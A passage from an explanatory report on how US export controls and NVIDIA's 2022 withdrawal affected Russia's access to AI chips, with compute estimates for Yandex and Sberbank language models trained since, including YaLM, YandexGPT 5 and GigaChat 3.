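Russia did have general-purpose processors, notably the Elbrus and Baikal lines. Such processors can run a server's operating system, prepare data and pass it to the GPUs, so Russian ones could in principle have replaced AMD's in that role, perhaps with some loss of speed. They could not have done the training itself. Even the AMD processors in Chervonenkis, which were among the best server chips of their generation, each peak at only about 4 trillion FLOP per second on 32-bit numbers. It would take about 76 of them to match the peak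 speed of one A100, and about 120,000 to match all of Chervonenkis.

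## What did the export controls cut off, and what has Russia trained since?

Russian companies lost official access to new NVIDIA chips in early March 2022, when NVIDIA stopped selling to Russia. The US export licence requirement that named the A100 is often treated as the cut-off, but it came almost six months later, in late August. Russian companies could still use the chips they already owned, and Yandex and Sberbank have since trained models that took more computing than YaLM.

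### The February rule

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence, meaning government permission, before exporting a very wide range of goods to Russia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) covers everything in Categories 3 to 9 of the department's control list. These include electronics (Category 3), computers (4), and telecommunications and information security (5), according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Issues New Export Controls on Russia*. The bureau said it would refuse most licence applications.

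The rule also applied to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. That mattered for the A100, which NVIDIA designs in California and TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

The rule works by category, so its effect on the A100 depended on how NVIDIA had classified the chip. If it was classified as electronics or as a computer part, it needed a licence that the bureau would almost certainly have refused. But data-centre hardware often contains encryption functions, and exporters may then classify it under information security. The February rule kept an exception for encryption products, available to all buyers except Russian government bodies and state-owned companies. Sberbank is state-owned and could not have used the exception, but Yandex was private and may still have had a legal route to some hardware.

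The Bureau of Industry and Security later narrowed that route. By 2024, its *License Exceptions* limited the encryption exception to certain civilian users, essentially the subsidiaries, joint ventures and regular employees of American and allied companies. The Dutch registration of Yandex's parent company would have been a weak basis for a licence application, since the February rule excluded companies headquartered in Russia from its more lenient case-by-case review.

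### NVIDIA leaves, and the A100 gets its own rule

On Friday 4 March, NVIDIA confirmed that it was "not selling into Russia". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is the Latest Tech Titan to Suspend Its Russia Business* reported that the halt applied to all its products. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia suspends all sales to Russia, joining AMD and Intel* reported that US sanctions covered only some of them, so NVIDIA was going further than the law required. TSMC also stopped selling to Russia. It made the Baikal processors, so Russia lost the manufacturer of one of its own lines of general-purpose chips.

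YaLM's training run was ending at about the same time. Yandex published the model in June, more than three months after NVIDIA left the Russian market.

The notice about the A100 came on 26 August. SiliconANGLE's *US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Russia* (2022) reported that NVIDIA now needed a licence to send the A100, its successor the H100, or any system containing them to China or Russia. This closed any gap the February rule had left for the A100. The requirement also applied to future NVIDIA chips that roughly matched the A100 in both peak speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips.

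The notice put up to $400 million of NVIDIA's sales to China at risk in a single quarter but changed almost nothing for Russia. NVIDIA wrote in its filing, which Shacknews reproduced in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, "The Company does not sell products to customers in Russia." The shorthand probably arose because August 2022 is an important date in the history of chip controls on China and the same notice names Russia.

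In October, after Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, NVIDIA closed its Russian office and offered employees there jobs in other countries, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Confirms Complete Russia Withdrawal*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Cease All Russia Operations as Ukraine War Rages On* (2022) makes clear that shipments had stopped earlier, though some accounts treat the office closure as the cut-off.

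### How many chips Russia stopped receiving

NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, estimated that the absence of sales to Russia would cost the data-centre business $100 million in the quarter from May to July 2022, Fierce Sensors reported in *Nvidia outlook weighed down by macro issues*. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2022) gives data-centre revenue of $3.75 billion for the previous quarter, so Russia's share would have been under 3%.

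This was a large loss for Russia. If an A100 cost between $10,000 and $15,000, $100 million would have bought about 7,000 to 10,000 of them, while Russia's listed supercomputers had about 4,700 when YaLM's training began. NVIDIA may therefore have expected to sell Russia more AI hardware in three months than all those machines contained.

That is an upper limit because data-centre revenue also includes network equipment and cheaper chips. One quarter's forecast could also reflect a single big order. But even if only a third of the money was spent on A100s, Russia would have added at least 2,200 of them in the quarter, more than Yandex's largest supercomputer had.

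### How long Yandex expected its data centres to last

Export controls stop deliveries, but an owner can keep running A100s that are already installed without anyone's permission. Problems build up slowly as chips fail, spare parts run out and newer models appear that the owner cannot buy.

On 3 March, the day before NVIDIA confirmed its halt, Yandex (2022) told investors it believed its data-centre capacity and other critical technology would let it operate normally for "at least the next 12 to 18 months". That period would end between March and September 2023. Yandex said its operations could suffer if suppliers stayed away for longer and it found no alternatives.

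The estimate covered the whole business, including search, taxis and deliveries, so it is weak evidence about AI training. A company can keep a search engine running on old servers and still have no spare capacity to train a bigger language model. It can also give training priority and leave its other services short of servers.

Yandex sounded more confident in public that autumn. In September 2022 it began building a data centre with 3,800 server racks and a design capacity of 63 megawatts, 50% more than its most powerful existing site, and reported no problems with equipment supply, according to ICT.Moscow's *Yandex Building Company’s Most Powerful Data Center in Russia* (2022). The company did not say what it would put in the racks, but the design allowed about 16 kilowatts for each, enough for two servers with eight A100s each. The building could in principle have powered some 60,000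 A100s, so neither electricity nor floor space was likely to limit Yandex's AI work.

Yandex was gloomier in its annual report for 2022, which it filed with US regulators the following spring. It warned that export controls might materially harm its access to foreign hardware and software suppliers, and described access to international technology in Russia as "severely restricted". Companies list risks broadly in annual reports and write building announcements to reassure, so the truth probably lies between the two. Yandex could evidently still obtain ordinary servers, but neither document shows whether it could obtain GPUs.

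### The 2024 split

The war eventually led Yandex's Dutch parent company to sell the Russian business to a group of Russian managers and investors. The buyers got more than 95% of the revenue, assets and employees, according to Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*. The parent kept about 1,300 employees.

The parent company also kept a data centre in Finland and four international businesses, including the cloud company Nebius AI, as Data Center Dynamics reported in *Yandex sells Russian assets, hopes shares can resume trading on Nasdaq*. The deal, worth about $5.4 billion, closed on 15 July 2024, and the parent took the name Nebius Group. Marrow reported for Reuters in *Yandex split finalised as Russian assets sold in $5.4 bln deal* that Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh, would run it.

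The Russian company kept the Yandex name, the search engine and Alice, and presumably the three supercomputers of 2021, which were all in Russia. Nebius had the Finnish data centre that Yandex had built, so any count of Russian computing after July 2024 should leave it out. More importantly, Nebius could buy from NVIDIA. Tom's Hardware's *'Russia’s Google’ exits the country* reported that Nebius planned to triple its deployments of NVIDIA chips.

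### Chips that arrived anyway

The best-documented grey-market route runs through India. In October 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing trade records, that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server, a PowerEdge XE9680, holds eight GPUs, usually H100s or a comparable AMD chip.

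If every server was full, the shipments contained almost 8,900 GPUs. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion FLOP per second, a little over three times an A100's, so 8,900 H100s would equal roughly 28,000 A100s. That is about six times the A100 capacity of Russia's listed machines at the end of 2021, and all of it would have come through one exporter in five months.

The number of servers and their declared value come from trade records. The number of GPUs is inferred from the server model, and the average price, about $270,000 per server, is what one would expect to pay for a machine full of H100s. The records don't show who ended up using the servers or whether anyone connected them into a cluster that could train a large model. Servers scattered among banks, ministries and resellers would be useful for running AI models but of little use for training them.

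Russian companies may also get computing power by renting GPUs in foreign data centres or buying Chinese AI chips, but neither amount can be estimated with confidence. Renting GPUs abroad leaves no customs record. At the start of 2025, President Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI, but the order doesn't show that any chips were delivered, and Chinese chipmakers have struggled to meet demand at home.

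### The models

In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Sberbank launched a chatbot called GigaChat and Yandex launched one using its new model, YandexGPT. That summer Sberbank published the weights of ruGPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter model related to GigaChat, and disclosed that the main stage of training had taken about 45 days on 512 V100s, followed by a shorter stage on 200 A100s. Sberbank had owned enough of both GPUs since 2021. At 30% utilisation, the main stage comes to about 0.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of YaLM's total.

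Yandex published weights again in February 2025. YandexGPT 5 Lite has only 8 billion parameters, but Yandex trained it from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as YaLM. The six-operations rule gives:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is four times YaLM's training compute, but pre-war hardware could still have supplied it. Chervonenkis, the largest of Yandex's 2021 machines, would have taken about ten weeks at 24% utilisation.

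Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro, the larger model in the same generation, by continuing to train Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a version with 32 billion parameters would have taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 11 months on Chervonenkis. Starting from Alibaba's weights let Yandex benefit from that training without repeating the computation.

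Sberbank, by contrast, said it had trained GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch. It released the model with open weights in November 2025. The model has 702 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 36 billion parameters. Only those count in the six-operations rule, so each trillion tokens of training takes about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than YaLM's entire run.

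Christofari Neo, Sberbank's A100 machine from 2021, would take about six weeks to train on each trillion tokens at 24% utilisation. Developers commonly train models this size on ten trillion tokens or more, which would have occupied Neo for over a year. Sberbank therefore probably has considerably more computing power than it listed before the war, though it is unclear where it came from.

### The official target

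Little of this new hardware appears in the TOP500, where Chervonenkis has slipped to 101st place. Russia's national AI strategy, which Putin revised in February 2024, calls for at least 10^18 FLOP per second of supercomputing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073 × 10^18 in 2022. The 2022 figure matches the combined LINPACK scores of the seven Russian machines on the November 2021 TOP500 list, so the government seems to have taken its baseline from that list, which would leave out any machines not on it. Around 25,000 H100s would be enough to reach the target, and xAI had about four times that many in a single cluster by the end of 2024.

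### Did the controls hold Russia back?

There is good evidence that the export controls reduced Russia's access to GPUs. Judging by NVIDIA's forecast, Russian buyers had been about to spend heavily, but they then had to turn to middlemen. German Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. The effect must also have grown over time. Yandex's 3,776 listed A100s were a strong fleet in early 2022, but at 24% utilisation they would need about 52 years to match the training compute of xAI's Grok-3.

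Yandex trained YaLM before any of the controls existed, using about a fifth of its A100s at 13% utilisation, so chip supply was not what limited it. Money became a problem at almost the same time as chip supply. In March 2022 the holders of Yandex's convertible notes were about to gain the right to demand $1.25 billion, which the company told investors it could not pay in full. The halt in trading of its shares in New York also made it hard to use share awards to keep staff, and its annual report warned that the war and the partial mobilisation of September 2022 might drive employees away.

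Yandex also built YandexGPT 5 Pro on Qwen partly by choice. Many companies that can buy all the NVIDIA chips they want still build on Qwen because it is cheap and good, so YandexGPT 5 Pro is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it first appears.

The two explanations apply to training runs of different sizes. Yandex could have afforded the hardware for a run of about 10^24 FLOP in a normal market, and the controls probably delayed it and raised its costs. But it would have struggled to pay for a cluster like xAI's, with 100,000 H100s, even if NVIDIA had been willing to sell it one. At around $30,000 per chip, the H100s would cost about $3 billion. At the end of February 2022, Yandex had $615 million in dollars and euros and 47 billion roubles, then worth roughly another half a billion dollars.
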